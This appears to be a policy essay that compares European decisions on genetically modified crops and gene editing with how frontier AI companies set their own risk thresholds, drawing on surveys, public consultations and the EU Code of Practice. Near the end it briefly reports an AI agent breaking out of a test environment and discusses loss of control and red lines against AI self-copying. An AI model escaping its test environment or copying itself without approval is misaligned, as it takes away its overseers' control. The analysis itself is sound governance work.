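The researchers also interviewed officials, scientists, company staff and campaigners, and watched them at meetings. They found ten widespread beliefs about the public, which they call myths. Campaigners shared several of them.

| Belief about the public | What the groups said |
|---|---|
| People object because they do not understand the science | They knew little genetics, but their objections rested on how institutions, people and living things behave |
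| People are either for or against modified organisms | The same person often argued both ways |
| They accept medical uses and refuse food | Broadly true, but they also cited need, doctors' advice and better monitoring of medicines |
| Europeans selfishly ignore the hungry in poor countries | They thought feeding the hungry a good aim and doubted that companies would pursue it |
| They want labels only so that they can choose | They also wanted to send companies a message by boycott, and to trace any harm |
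| They wrongly think these crops uniquely unnatural | They called pesticides and some conventional breeding unnatural too |
| They lost trust in regulators because of mad cow disease | They saw that scandal as a typical case of how institutions behave |
| They demand zero risk | They expected uncertainty and objected when officials denied it |
| Their real objections are ethical or political, and unrelated to science | Their moral complaints were often about how narrowly experts had assessed the risk |
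| Sensational media manipulate them | They allowed for the bias of each source, including campaigners |

Officials often supported the first belief with a 1999 survey that asked Europeans whether ordinary tomatoes lack genes while modified ones have them. In the survey, 35% answered wrongly, 35% answered correctly and 30% said they did not know, but Marris and colleagues heard people claim that 70% had answered wrongly.

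"Myth" is a strong word for some of these beliefs, since people did know little genetics, prefer medical uses and want labels. The researchers were mainly disputing the officials' explanations for these facts. The finding about zero risk matters most in practice. Officials who think the public wants certainty will say that there is no evidence of harm. The groups repeatedly singled out this phrase as evasive, because a lack of evidence of harm is different from evidence that there is none.

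The study has limits. Some of the researchers had reached similar conclusions from British groups in 1996, and they built their methods on that work. All five national teams also used a common plan for analysing the discussions, which could have made the results look more alike than they were. Marris and colleagues considered this possibility and rejected it, but they conceded that only comparison with other teams' research could settle it. They also did not try to predict what people would buy. Someone who speaks as a concerned citizen in a discussion group may behave differently when shopping and offered a cheap tin of genetically modified tomatoes.

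### Did the narrow question cause the dispute?

PABE supports a view, later common among advocates of responsible innovation, that officials could consider only harm and so could not answer people who asked about need, control and responsibility. On this view, each assurance of safety confirmed people's suspicion that nobody was listening, better risk communication was useless, and the remedy was to discuss the purposes of research long before a product was ready for sale.

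The 1990 law offers some support. If people had only wanted regulators to be more careful, a precautionary law should have satisfied them. In 2001 the EU replaced it with a stricter one, Directive 2001/18, which required assessors to consider indirect and long-term effects and companies to monitor crops after approval. The EU later also required labels on food made from modified crops. Many governments still opposed the crops, so a fuller account of the harms was evidently not enough for them.

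PABE's own results count against the simplest version of this reading. The researchers rated the intensity of the controversy in each country from 0 to 5, according to how far it had spread beyond specialists into politics, the courts, the shops and the streets. In Germany the controversy peaked in the late 1980s and was fairly calm by 1996. In France there was almost none until the winter of 1996, when it broke out. It broke out in Britain in 1999 and in Italy in 2000. In Spain it never spread far, although farmers there started growing modified maize on a fairly large scale in 1997.

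Yet the groups in all five countries asked much the same questions. The British and French groups also asked the same questions in late 1999 as they had a year earlier, although the dispute had become much fiercer. Views this similar cannot explain why disputes broke out in some places and not in others. Marris and colleagues also draw this conclusion. They think public concern can exist for years without a controversy, and that a controversy needs people who are able and willing to act on that concern and an occasion to do so.

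The United States is evidence against the idea that a narrow focus on risk was enough to cause the revolt in Europe. American regulators treated modified crops largely as an extension of ordinary plant breeding and asked even less about them than European regulators did, yet American farmers planted the same soya and maize on millions of hectares with much less public argument. It is more plausible that the narrow focus on risk left people's concerns unanswered, and that other events determined whether those concerns became a political force.

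### Mad cows, supermarkets and campaigners

One such event was the crisis over BSE, or mad cow disease. In March 1996, after years of official assurances that British beef was safe, the British government announced that the disease had probably passed to people. The modified soya arrived eight months later, and the French newspaper *Libération* printed the headline "Beware of mad soya!" The crisis helps to explain why people distrusted official statements. It does less to explain the timing of the opposition, because the British public stayed calm about modified food for more than two years afterwards. Participants in the groups also mentioned asbestos, pesticides and pollution as examples of the same official behaviour.

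Campaign groups did much to turn concern into action. Greenpeace blocked shipments, published blacklists of food companies and took the French government to court. French farmers led by José Bové destroyed field trials and used their prosecutions to publicise their cause. But the same organisations had much less success elsewhere. The British public barely noticed Greenpeace's action against soya ships in 1996. Marris and colleagues argue that campaigners cannot create a lasting controversy about just any subject, and often fail to interest people in issues that the campaigners themselves consider vital.

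Governments also contributed to the dispute. The researchers trace the French controversy largely to the state's contradictory decisions on Bt176, which puzzled companies and farmers' unions as well as the public. In Britain, the controversy grew after August 1998, when the scientist Arpad Pusztai said on television that modified potatoes had harmed laboratory rats. Other scientists disputed the experiment, and Pusztai lost the right to speak about it. Greenpeace then helped a group of international scientists protest publicly, and newspapers ran the story for months.

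Supermarkets responded to public worry by refusing to sell modified food. By July 1999, three large British chains had received so many calls from customers that they removed modified ingredients from their own products, then stopped selling any product that contained them. Most of the others followed, and German chains cited the refusals abroad when they changed their policies. The chains had little to lose, since modified soya made their biscuits neither cheaper nor better. Because a few chains sold most of Britain's food, they could close the market to modified products even if most shoppers had no firm opinion.

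A strong alternative to the explanation about purposes is that the first modified crops offered shoppers no benefit. They made weeding and pest control easier for farmers and earned money for seed companies. By contrast, two British supermarket chains had been selling a paste made from modified tomatoes since 1996. It was clearly labelled and cheaper by weight than ordinary paste, and it sold well until the controversy reached it. Many in the industry concluded that people would accept modified food once it benefited them.

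PABE's researchers reply that the groups were asking about benefits to society and to people in need, as well as to themselves. Both accounts could be true, since people can buy a cheap product and still think its makers should explain why anyone needs it. But the paste is evidence of what shoppers actually did, which the groups could not provide. People could also easily avoid the paste, whereas soya was in hundreds of foods without a label, so the paste supports the view that choice mattered as well as price.

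Trade interests also had some influence. European farmers gained when American maize exports to the EU almost stopped because any shipment might contain varieties that the EU had not approved. But protectionism is a poor explanation for the whole dispute. European companies had invested heavily in modified crops, and the Swiss company Novartis owned Bt176. The EU also kept importing millions of tonnes of modified soya for animal feed because it could not grow enough soya itself.

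None of these explanations is sufficient alone, and most depend on one another. Supermarkets responded to callers, whom newspapers and campaigners had alerted, and the campaigners relied on worries that people already had. With only five countries and several causes in each, nobody can say how much each cause contributed.

### Britain asks the public, the scientists and the fields

In 2002 the British government announced that it would consult the public before deciding whether farmers could grow modified crops commercially. It organised a review of the science, a study of the economics and a public debate called *GM Nation?*. It was also waiting for the results of large field trials.

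An independent board ran the debate on a budget of about £500,000. It first held workshops to find out what members of the public wanted to discuss. More than 600 meetings took place around the country in June and July 2003, most of them local and organised by volunteers. About 20,000 people attended, and about 37,000 returned a questionnaire. More than half of the respondents said they never wanted to see modified crops grown in Britain. Large majorities thought that profit drove the technology more than the public interest did, and that it would benefit producers rather than ordinary people.

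These results seem to show that people rejected the crops' purposes, but the respondents were self-selected. Fewer than one British adult in a thousand returned the form, and those with strong views had the most reason to do so. The organisers had foreseen this, so they recruited 77 people who had taken no part in the dispute. These people discussed the subject in small groups, spent two weeks learning more about it and met again. They too became more worried about the risks as they learned, but also more willing to see benefits for medicine and for poor countries.

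Academics who evaluated the debate also commissioned a survey of about 1,400 people. Just over a third opposed modified food, about one in eight supported it, and the largest group, about four in ten, took neither side. Most respondents had doubts about the long-term effects. The debate therefore correctly showed that the public was uneasy, but it greatly exaggerated how many people had made up their minds. A House of Commons committee criticised the government for giving the debate too little time and money to reach people who were not already interested.

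The science review also came too late for the debate, appearing on 21 July, three days after it closed. A panel of about two dozen experts, including Andy Stirling, had reviewed some 600 papers under David King, the government's chief scientific adviser. The panel found that the modified crops then on the market posed a very low risk to human health and were unlikely to invade the countryside. Its main worry was that farmers who grew herbicide-tolerant crops might kill so many weeds that birds and insects would lose their food. The economic study, published earlier in July, forecast that the available crops would bring British farmers only small benefits in the short term, because few customers wanted them.

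The field trials tested the worry about weeds. Researchers split about 60 fields in half for each of three crops, beet, spring oilseed rape and maize. The farmer sowed one half with an ordinary variety and weeded it as usual, and sowed the other with a herbicide-tolerant variety and sprayed it with the weedkiller it tolerates. Comparing halves of the same field removed most differences in soil, weather and farmer.

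The results came out in October 2003. Weeds in the modified beet and rape produced between a third and a sixth as much plant matter and seed as those in the ordinary crops, and there were fewer of some insects. Weeds in the modified maize had 82% more plant matter late in the season than those in ordinary maize. But most farmers had treated the ordinary maize with atrazine, a powerful weedkiller that the EU was about to ban, which made the comparison more favourable to the modified maize. A later analysis found that the ban would reduce this advantage but not remove it. In every crop, the difference came from how farmers controlled weeds, and the modification mattered because it let them use a different weedkiller.

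In March 2004 the government refused the beet and the oilseed rape and approved the maize in principle, with conditions. Bayer, which owned the maize, withdrew it within weeks, saying that the conditions made it uneconomic. The public debate had produced strong opinions about profit and need, but the government judged each crop by its effects on wildlife. This was a sound use of the trials, and risk assessors can fairly claim that they had widened their question to cover something the public cared about. But most of the people who had filled in the questionnaires would not have learned from the decision who wanted the crops.

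### The safety record and the costs of refusal

The US National Academies of Sciences reviewed more than 900 publications in 2016 and found no good evidence that the modified crops on sale were more dangerous to eat than conventional ones. European researchers had reached a similar view in 2010, after 25 years of EU-funded projects. People who refused the crops because they feared for their health were very probably mistaken.

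The environmental record is more mixed. The same American review described glyphosate-resistant weeds as a major problem for farmers, and some insect pests have also adapted to the crops meant to kill them. Participants in the PABE groups had predicted resistance in 1998 from what they knew about antibiotics and pesticides. Heavy use of ordinary weedkillers also causes this kind of resistance, so it is more a problem with a way of farming than a danger specific to genetic modification.

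Refusing modified crops also had drawbacks, as Sunstein's objection to precaution implies. In 2014, Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined the results of 147 studies and found that farmers who adopted modified crops had on average used 37% less chemical pesticide, harvested 22% more and earned 68% more profit, with the largest gains in developing countries. The gains came mostly from insect-resistant crops, and weedkiller use did not fall. Europe's refusal probably did Europeans little harm, because they had plenty of food and the first crops offered them little. It may have harmed others more. In 2002, during a severe food shortage, Zambia turned down American maize offered as aid, partly out of concern for health and partly for fear of losing exports to Europe.

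Strict approval also affected who could compete. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026), in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, put the cost of developing a modified crop under the EU's rules at several tens of millions of euros, and note that only large multinational companies can afford it. They favour gene editing, but this cost is also a problem for opponents of modified crops, many of whom disliked the power of large seed companies, because it protects those companies from smaller rivals.

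### Refusing without a safety reason

The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the moratorium at the World Trade Organization in 2003. In 2006 its panel ruled that the EU had broken trade rules by delaying its approvals without good reason. It also ruled against bans that six member countries had imposed under the safeguard clause, because the bans were not based on proper risk assessments and the EU's own scientific committees had found no grounds for them. The panel did not decide whether modified crops were safe.

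The EU resumed approving genetically modified products in 2004, but its governments remained divided, and those that wanted to keep the crops out still had to argue that they were dangerous. France banned an insect-resistant maize called MON810 in 2008. Its highest administrative court struck down that ban in 2011 and a later one in 2013, each time because the government had not shown a serious risk. If the government objected to the kind of farming involved, the law gave it a strong reason to present its objections as fears about safety.

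Since March 2015, Directive 2015/412 has allowed EU countries to ban the growing of a modified crop that the EU has approved, for reasons such as land use, farm policy, social and economic effects, or keeping modified material out of other products. These reasons must not contradict the EU's safety assessment. A government can also ask the company, through the Commission, to exclude its territory from the approval, and must give reasons only if the company objects.

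Nearly all of them took this second route. By October 2015, 17 countries had asked for their whole territory to be excluded, and so had Scotland, Wales, Northern Ireland and the Belgian region of Wallonia. The companies did not object. Farmers in the EU were growing only one modified crop, MON810, and they continued to grow it mainly in Spain.

The speed of these requests suggests that many governments had wanted to refuse for reasons they could not state under the old law. It also suggests that openly allowing such reasons can take pressure off the safety assessment, because a minister who dislikes a crop no longer has to attack the scientists who approved it. But we cannot tell from the requests what the reasons were. A government could have been thinking of small farms, organic exports, voters or a lingering fear about health, and the easier route let it refuse without saying which. The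 law gave governments a right to refuse without requiring anyone to hold the discussion about purposes that the PABE researchers had recommended.

The right of EU countries to refuse modified crops also covers only cultivation. In April 2015 the Commission proposed a similar right to refuse modified food and animal feed, but the European Parliament rejected the idea that October. Many members feared that it would bring back border checks inside the single market and could not work when farmers depended on imported soya. A country can therefore forbid its farmers to grow a crop but still import it as animal feed. Governments would find it much harder to accept reasons other than risk for a product on which a whole industry depends than for one they can refuse at little cost.

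### The 2026 rules on gene editing

Newer gene-editing methods have reopened the argument. Tools such as CRISPR let scientists change a plant's own DNA at a chosen place, often without adding genes from another species. According to Regnault-Roger and colleagues, about 92% of reported edits are small changes of the simplest type, which standard tests usually cannot distinguish from natural mutations. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants made by these methods fell under the existing law on modified organisms. The European Commission proposed lighter rules in 2023, and Parliament and the member states adopted them on 17 June 2026. The new rules came into force on 16 July 2026 but will not apply until 17 July 2028, so edited plants face the old procedure until then.

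The new law divides edited plants into two categories. According to the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026), the first covers plants with a limited number of changes that could also have arisen through conventional breeding. Once officials have verified this, the plants are exempt from most of the law on genetically modified organisms. Plants with more complex changes fall into the second category and still need a risk assessment, an authorisation and a label. Member states can refuse to let farmers grow them.

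The category depends mostly on how far a plant's genes differ from those of conventional plants, which is a risk-based test. But at Parliament's request, plants that tolerate weedkillers or produce a known insecticide cannot enter the first category, however small the genetic change. Breeders have produced herbicide-tolerant crops by conventional methods for decades, so a small edit for this trait could easily meet the ordinary test. Lawmakers were therefore also considering how farmers would use the plant, as researchers had in the British field trials. They did not ban the trait, but its intended use now helps determine how much scrutiny it receives. The law also requires officials to monitor how edited plants affect sustainability.

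The purposes of the research have also changed since 1996. Regnault-Roger and colleagues report that, of more than 1,000 studies of edited crops, 324 concern resistance to disease, drought and similar stresses, and only 59 concern tolerance of weedkillers. If the main objection to the first modified crops was their lack of benefit, edited crops should meet less opposition, provided that the useful ones reach the market. Participants in the PABE groups had heard many promises of useful crops and doubted that companies would keep them.

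Critics object mainly on behalf of people who want to choose whether to use edited plants. *New GMOs* (2026), an article published by EUbusiness, accused Parliament of failing to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. Breeders worry that companies will patent edited plants and restrict access to them. In response, the law requires companies to declare relevant patents when they apply for the first category and provides for a voluntary code on fair licensing. Every bag of seed in that category will be labelled, and a public database will list the varieties. But food made from them will need no label, so shoppers who want to avoid it will have to buy organic food, whose producers are not allowed to use edited plants.

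## Who decides how much AI risk is acceptable?

The companies that build frontier AI models mostly decide for themselves how dangerous a model may be, by choosing the capability thresholds in their frontier safety frameworks. No parliament votes on this. By contrast, European ministers voted on genetically modified crops, which their governments fought over for years, and a government can now keep an approved crop out of its own fields.

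The 16 companies that made commitments at Seoul in 2024 agreed to define their thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". They also agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as academics and the public take part in assessing the risks, so a company could meet this commitment by stating that no outsiders take part.

Companies have set their own thresholds for severe harm, and these differ. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI's threshold for misuse of its models is more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An attack that killed 500 people would therefore meet xAI's threshold but not OpenAI's. Neither company states what probability of such harm it would consider unacceptable.

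To score well on consultation in SaferAI's comparison of company frameworks, a company needed a structured process for seeking the public's views on its risk tolerance, and conditions under which it had to ask regulators for theirs. Stelling and colleagues gave 0% to eleven of the twelve companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Google DeepMind got 10% for drawing on published research and on information shared in industry forums, neither of which involves the public or a regulator.

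Companies may consult governments privately without writing it into their frameworks, and some let government institutes test their models. But a tester who checks a model against the company's threshold has no say in setting that threshold. SaferAI's scoring also gives companies little reason to change, because going from zero to full marks on this criterion would raise a company's overall score by less than one percentage point.

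### Three reasons to involve the public

Daniel Fiorino, a political scientist who worked at the US Environmental Protection Agency, gave three reasons for public participation in a 1990 article that scholars still cite (summarised in Kiss, 2014, *Why Should the Public Participate in Environmental Decision-Making?*). The normative reason is that rule by technical experts is incompatible with democratic ideals. The substantive reason is that ordinary people's judgements about risk can be at least as sound as those of experts, who have blind spots. The instrumental reason is that participation makes decisions more legitimate and leads to better results.

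A standard example of public error supports the substantive reason more than it first seems to. People worry more about a hazardous waste site in their neighbourhood than about radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, although radon is the greater danger to their health. Fiorino (1989) argues that this is not irrational, because people are also judging what a decision does to their community, and a waste site, unlike radon, is there because somebody chose to put it there.

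How strongly each of the three reasons applies depends on the decision about AI. For a threshold on helping people make biological weapons, the normative reason applies fully, since an epidemic could kill people who have never used the model and gain nothing from it. The substantive reason applies only partly. Few people could judge whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work, though a laboratory technician may know better than a software engineer how often colleagues break safety rules. Public acceptance matters little from day to day because most people never hear of such a threshold, but it would matter a great deal after an attack, when the company would have to explain why it had thought the risk tolerable.

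All three reasons apply to the decision to release a general-purpose model. The model's benefits and harms fall on different people, who have a claim to be heard. Teachers, carers and office workers see effects that a developer cannot test for in advance, such as pupils no longer drafting their own essays. A company needs the public to accept its product, since people can refuse to use it or vote for politicians who will restrict it.

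### What experts say about who should decide

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), the largest survey of expert opinion on the subject, found very little support for the present arrangement. In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues invited 379 specialists to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), and 166 took part. Most of those invited belonged to an expert network run by the OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries, and the rest were AI researchers outside the network.

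| Who should set thresholds? | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | +1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The last of these had the lowest rating of all 98 statements. The experts also agreed strongly (+1.54) that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set.

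The respondents, who were largely experts themselves, rated academic institutions highest (+1.43) and the public lowest (+0.66) when asked who should provide input. AI companies (+1.12) scored slightly higher than the people most affected by the risks (+1.04). Some respondents warned that the public often lacks the technical knowledge to contribute much.

The researchers also ran an online consultation open to anyone, which drew 45 participants. Participants had to log in to a website and write answers to questions on topics such as thresholds based on computing power. The organisers had advertised it by blog post, email and LinkedIn, and at least three participants had also answered the expert survey. The consultation collected useful comments from specialists, but it provides almost no evidence of what the wider public would tolerate. No company or government had committed to acting on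 the survey or the consultation, and Schuett and colleagues report no threshold that changed because of them.

### What the public says

In an earlier exercise, a company did commit to listening. Over two weeks in June 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project, an American non-profit, asked 1,000 people, chosen to match the US population, to complete a sentence about AI safety that began "I want to make sure…". Participants saw two possible endings at a time and chose the one they preferred, according to the project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023). They could also add their own. The final pool held 136 statements, 92 from the organisers and 44 from participants.

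Participants wrote all five of the highest-ranked statements. In the top one, a participant wanted people to fully understand these systems, because relying on something they do not understand is "a huge concern". The lowest-ranked statement was a call to get rid of regulations and let the technology run wild. When the organisers grouped the statements, oversight, public understanding and governance ranked above every specific danger, including misuse. These groupings deserve some caution because the organisers drew them up and two of the top three contained only five statements each.

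Six participants then met OpenAI staff. One, a regular ChatGPT user, feared that AI could lead people to stop thinking independently, just as satellite navigation had led them to stop memorising routes.

OpenAI had agreed to attend the meeting and respond to the findings. It agreed in its reply that overreliance needed better evaluation and pointed to work it was already doing, but announced no change to any threshold. Two months later, it published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which tracked cyberattacks, weapons, persuasion and models acting autonomously, but not overreliance, the participants' chief worry. OpenAI alone decided which harms to include, though a company could reasonably argue that a slow loss of skills doesn't belong in a framework for catastrophes.

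The organisers also removed statements that they thought nobody could act on, including one that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL". This made sense for an exercise meant to design safety tests, but it prevented participants from voting on whether to build the technology. A ranking also cannot be used to set a limit on risk, because it shows which dangers worry people more but not how much of each they would accept.

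Opinion polls have the same weakness. In a 2025 Gallup survey of more than 3,000 American adults, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. In a British survey of about 3,500 people, published that year by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 88% thought it important that the government or regulators be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm.

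These large majorities make it hard to argue that the public is content to leave safety to the companies. But someone who wants strict rules might accept a one in 1,000 chance of a disaster or insist on one in a million, and neither poll measured which level people would accept. The polls also weren't tied to a decision, so no threshold depended on the answers.

Longer discussions could achieve more, because people can ask questions and change their minds. The best-known recent examples concern how AI should behave. In 2025 Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and a group of companies including Meta and Microsoft set up a forum for members of the public in the United States and India to discuss AI agents. The same year, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people from many countries how its models should answer contested questions, compared their views with its written rules for the models,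 and revised some of the rules. This is good evidence that a company can revise its documents in response to public opinion when it wants to, but OpenAI has not done the same with the thresholds for weapons or for AI research.

### Writing the European Code

The EU's Code of Practice is the strongest example of outsiders shaping the duties of frontier developers. Nearly 1,000 people joined the opening meeting in September 2024, representing AI developers, other businesses, universities, campaign groups and copyright holders. Thirteen independent experts led the working groups and wrote the text. They published three drafts for comment before the final version came out in July 2025.

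Participants applied to join, so they were mostly specialists and organisations with an interest in the result. The process had no panel of ordinary citizens chosen by lot. The developers also had separate workshops with the chairs, and campaigners complained that this gave the companies privileged access. The drafters had reason to hold these workshops, because they needed technical information that only developers had and because signing was voluntary. Both facts also gave the developers bargaining power that a patients' group or a trade union lacked.

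Consultation changed the text, though not always in the ways campaigners wanted. Early drafts required every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. The third draft made this assessment optional, despite protests from civil society groups.

The final Code also requires each company to justify why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, which improves on the vague wording of most voluntary frameworks. But the company still chooses the acceptable level itself. After more than nine months of work by nearly a thousand people and the EU's AI Office, the Code requires companies to explain their thresholds and does not change any particular threshold.

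### Expertise, speed and secrecy

The most common objection to involving the public is that people do not understand the technology. Supporters of public involvement reply that people can judge how much danger is worth accepting for the technology's benefits without being able to judge whether a model can design a toxin. The public and experts may also agree on broad questions. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024, 58% of the public and 56% of the experts were more worried that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

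The objection is stronger when it concerns numbers. In an American study from the early 1990s, researchers asked people how much they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. People who respond like this to a hundredfold difference could easily give the same answer to risks of one in 10,000 and one in a million. An organiser would do better to offer comparisons, as HSE does with road accidents and lightning, and give people time to discuss them.

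Speed is a more practical difficulty, because no citizens' panel could review every model at the pace OpenAI releases them. The Collective Intelligence Project published its report four months after the voting, and the EU Code took more than nine months to write. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months after the press reported that the company had shelved the previous version.

A limit on risk does not need rewriting for each new model. The American nuclear safety goal, for example, dates from 1986 and has stayed in place through several generations of engineering. Fiorino's *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process* describes the view of the lawyer Robert Reich, who wanted officials to reserve public deliberation for decisions closely tied to social values or likely to affect future generations. Setting a limit on catastrophic risk is that kind of decision, while choosing a test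 for one new model is not. The limit would still need a review date, because people might accept more risk from AI if it began to cure common diseases.

People can set a limit on AI risk knowing only what could happen and how likely it is, but they cannot check whether a company has kept to that limit if the relevant details are secret. A developer cannot publish exactly which steps in making a pathogen its model can help with, and in November 2026 Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about its research.

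Harvey Brooks, whose work Fiorino reviews, suggested lay juries for technical disputes. The jurors would have time to study the issue, could question experts, and would be shielded from lobbyists and the press. They could also hear secret evidence, as criminal juries sometimes do. This would protect the details but somewhat reduce public confidence, because everyone else would have to trust the jurors. Trusting them would still be better than trusting the company, because they would own no shares in it.

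### Token consultation and whose public

A company can also hold a consultation and ignore it. Fiorino found that even the American participation movement of the 1960s and 1970s, which won legal rights, worked mainly through organised interest groups and lawsuits, and did little to bring citizens into discussion with officials. The Collective Intelligence Project proposes tying public input to an actual decision. An organiser could announce beforehand which threshold is open to change, who will decide, and by what date they must accept the public's recommendation or publish their reasons for rejecting it. OpenAI's 2023 promise to consider and respond to public input met only the last of these conditions, and only loosely.

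SaferAI's criterion would not catch the problem, because a company could earn marks with a well-documented process that never alters anything.

It is also unclear which country's public should decide. All the participants in the 2023 exercise were Americans, although people use ChatGPT nearly everywhere. The Seoul commitments mention the companies' home governments, which for most leading developers means the United States or China. The Collective Intelligence Project recommends consulting the public most relevant to each question, so a town would decide about AI in its own services and international bodies would consult on global agreements.

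That works for a town's services, but an epidemic would not stop at the border of the country that accepted the risk. Suppose one country tolerates a one in 1,000 chance per year that AI causes a catastrophe, and its neighbour tolerates one in 10,000. If people in the second country can use a model released in the first, they live with ten times the risk they chose. If the stricter limit applies everywhere, one cautious government can stop a technology that others want. The experts in Schuett's survey favoured internationally harmonised thresholds (+1.14), but averaging the two limits would still expose the second country to more risk than it accepted and give the first less of the technology than it wanted.

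### When experts disagree about the test

A common proposal is for a parliament, regulator or citizens' assembly to decide how much risk society will tolerate, and for experts to translate that limit into tests that developers can run. Britain did something like this at Canvey Island, where ministers judged the danger to residents only just tolerable and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) turned that judgement into a standard for other sites. HSE had the advantage that engineers knew a good deal about how often tanks and pipes fail.

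Suppose an assembly decides that a new model may add at most one chance in 1,000 a year of a major biological attack. Tests show that the model adds one in 1,000 to the chance that an attempt succeeds, if the attackers get past its filters. To find the yearly risk, experts must also estimate how many attempts people will make each year and how often the filters will fail. Three experts accept the test results but disagree about both estimates.

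| Expert | Attempts per year | Share in which filters fail | Added risk per year | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10% | 0.2 in 1,000 | Yes |
| B | 4 | 20% | 0.8 in 1,000 | Yes |
| C | 20 | 50% | 10 in 1,000 | No |

The assembly has set a clear limit but still has no decision. Two of the three experts would allow the release, but the average of all three estimates is about 3.7 in 1,000, well over the limit, because C's is so much higher than the others. If a developer may choose its own expert, it will choose A.

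The proposal can still work despite this kind of dispute if the assembly also decides in advance how to treat disagreement among the experts. It could require that most of their estimates, their average estimate, or every estimate be under the limit. These rules differ in how cautious they are, and choosing between them takes no knowledge of biology. The assembly should also say who appoints the experts. Schuett's respondents agreed strongly (+1.44) that companies may play down risks to stay under a threshold, which is a good reason not to let developers do the translating.

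Even independent experts will not end the argument. Fiorino describes Dorothy Nelkin's study of two disputes, one over a nuclear power station in New York State and the other over a new runway at Boston's airport. Expert advice clarified the choices but also increased the conflict, and people trusted the experts who supported their own side. An assembly that expected this could publish the assumptions behind each estimate, so that opponents would at least argue about C's figure of 20 attempts a year instead of C's motives.

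How to translate a limit into tests is still an open research question. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found unsolved problems at every stage of risk management, including the criteria for deciding how much risk is acceptable. The review left out communication and consultation to keep its scope manageable. Schuett's respondents were neutral (0.00) on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a release, mainly because they did not trust current estimates.

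The method fails if nobody can give a sensible estimate of the probability, as may be true of a model escaping its developer's control. A public body could then forbid an ability outright, whatever safeguards the company offers. Schuett and colleagues call such a limit a red line, and their respondents favoured having them (+1.01). In March 2024 a group of Western and Chinese scientists proposed several, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. People without technical training can debate a rule like that. Experts would still have to decide whether a given model had crossed the line, but they would no longer need to estimate how many people were planning an attack.

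## Where frontier AI policy stands between the two traditions

Testing a model and adding safeguards when it reaches a capability threshold resembles risk-based governance. But the threshold doesn't include a probability of harm, and it often describes an ability that no model had when the company wrote it. Preparing for such an ability is closer to what advocates of responsible innovation call anticipation. The table shows which of the main elements of both traditions appear in the companies' frontier safety policies and in the laws that now support them.

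| Tradition | Element | Present? | What the policies contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-based governance | Hazard identification | Partly | Most companies name weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and do little to look for unknown risks |
| | Probability estimates | No | Thresholds describe what a model can do |
| | Stated tolerance | Severity only | OpenAI counts thousands of deaths as severe and xAI more than 100, but neither gives an acceptable probability |
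| | Independent enforcement | Beginning | Companies judge their own results, though the EU can fine them and Illinois will require audits from 2028 |
| Responsible innovation | Anticipation | Partly | Anthropic declared a threshold met because of models it expected to build; OpenAI leaves out gradual harms |
| | Reflexivity | About methods | Anthropic publishes its testing mistakes and admits that it struggles to define its AI-research threshold |
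| | Inclusion | Almost none | Eleven of twelve companies scored zero for consulting the public or regulators on risk tolerance |
| | Responsiveness | On safeguards and timing | OpenAI's 2025 framework requires a halt at the "Critical" level until the company has specified safeguards |

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework leaves out gradual harms by design. The company tracks a danger only if the harm is plausible, severe, measurable through tests, impossible with the tools of 2021, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. These conditions are sensible for a policy on catastrophes, but they exclude a slow loss of skills or jobs before anyone has estimated how large it might be. OpenAI therefore makes its main framing decision before it runs any tests.

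Enforcement is weak because the company employs the people who assess its models. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out "Critical" hacking abilities in one of its models. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) says the *Financial Times* then reported that OpenAI had dismantled the Preparedness team, which assessed whether models had reached such levels. The company may have given the work to other staff, and the campaign group that published Bilge's article wants much stricter rules. Still, OpenAI had the power to dissolve the team, whereas Boeing has no such power over its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration.

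Developers do sometimes change course. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI says it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September, after one of its agents broke out of a test environment. Advocates of responsible innovation would call this responsiveness, but they also want a project's aim to be open to change, and no company's thresholds allow for that.

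### Three hazards in Stirling's matrix

Whether it makes sense to act on an AI system's capability without an estimate of the probability of harm depends on what kind of knowledge is missing. Three AI hazards each fall into a different cell of Stirling's matrix.

| Hazard | Is there a basis for probabilities? | Do people know and agree on the outcomes? | Cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals use AI to exploit a published software flaw | Yes, from records of past break-ins | Yes | Risk |
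| An amateur uses AI to make a biological weapon | No | Mostly | Uncertainty |
| Developers lose control of a model | No | No | Ignorance, with much ambiguity |

For the software flaw, a threshold based only on whether a model can exploit it leaves out the information a developer needs to compare responses. Suppose 10,000 companies use the faulty program, and criminals break into 2% of them a year at a cost of £50,000 each, for a yearly loss of £10 million. Tests suggest that a new model would triple the number of break-ins, raising the loss to £30 million. Blocking the model's help would save £20 million a year, while installing a £500 patch at every company would cost £5 million and save the whole £30 million.

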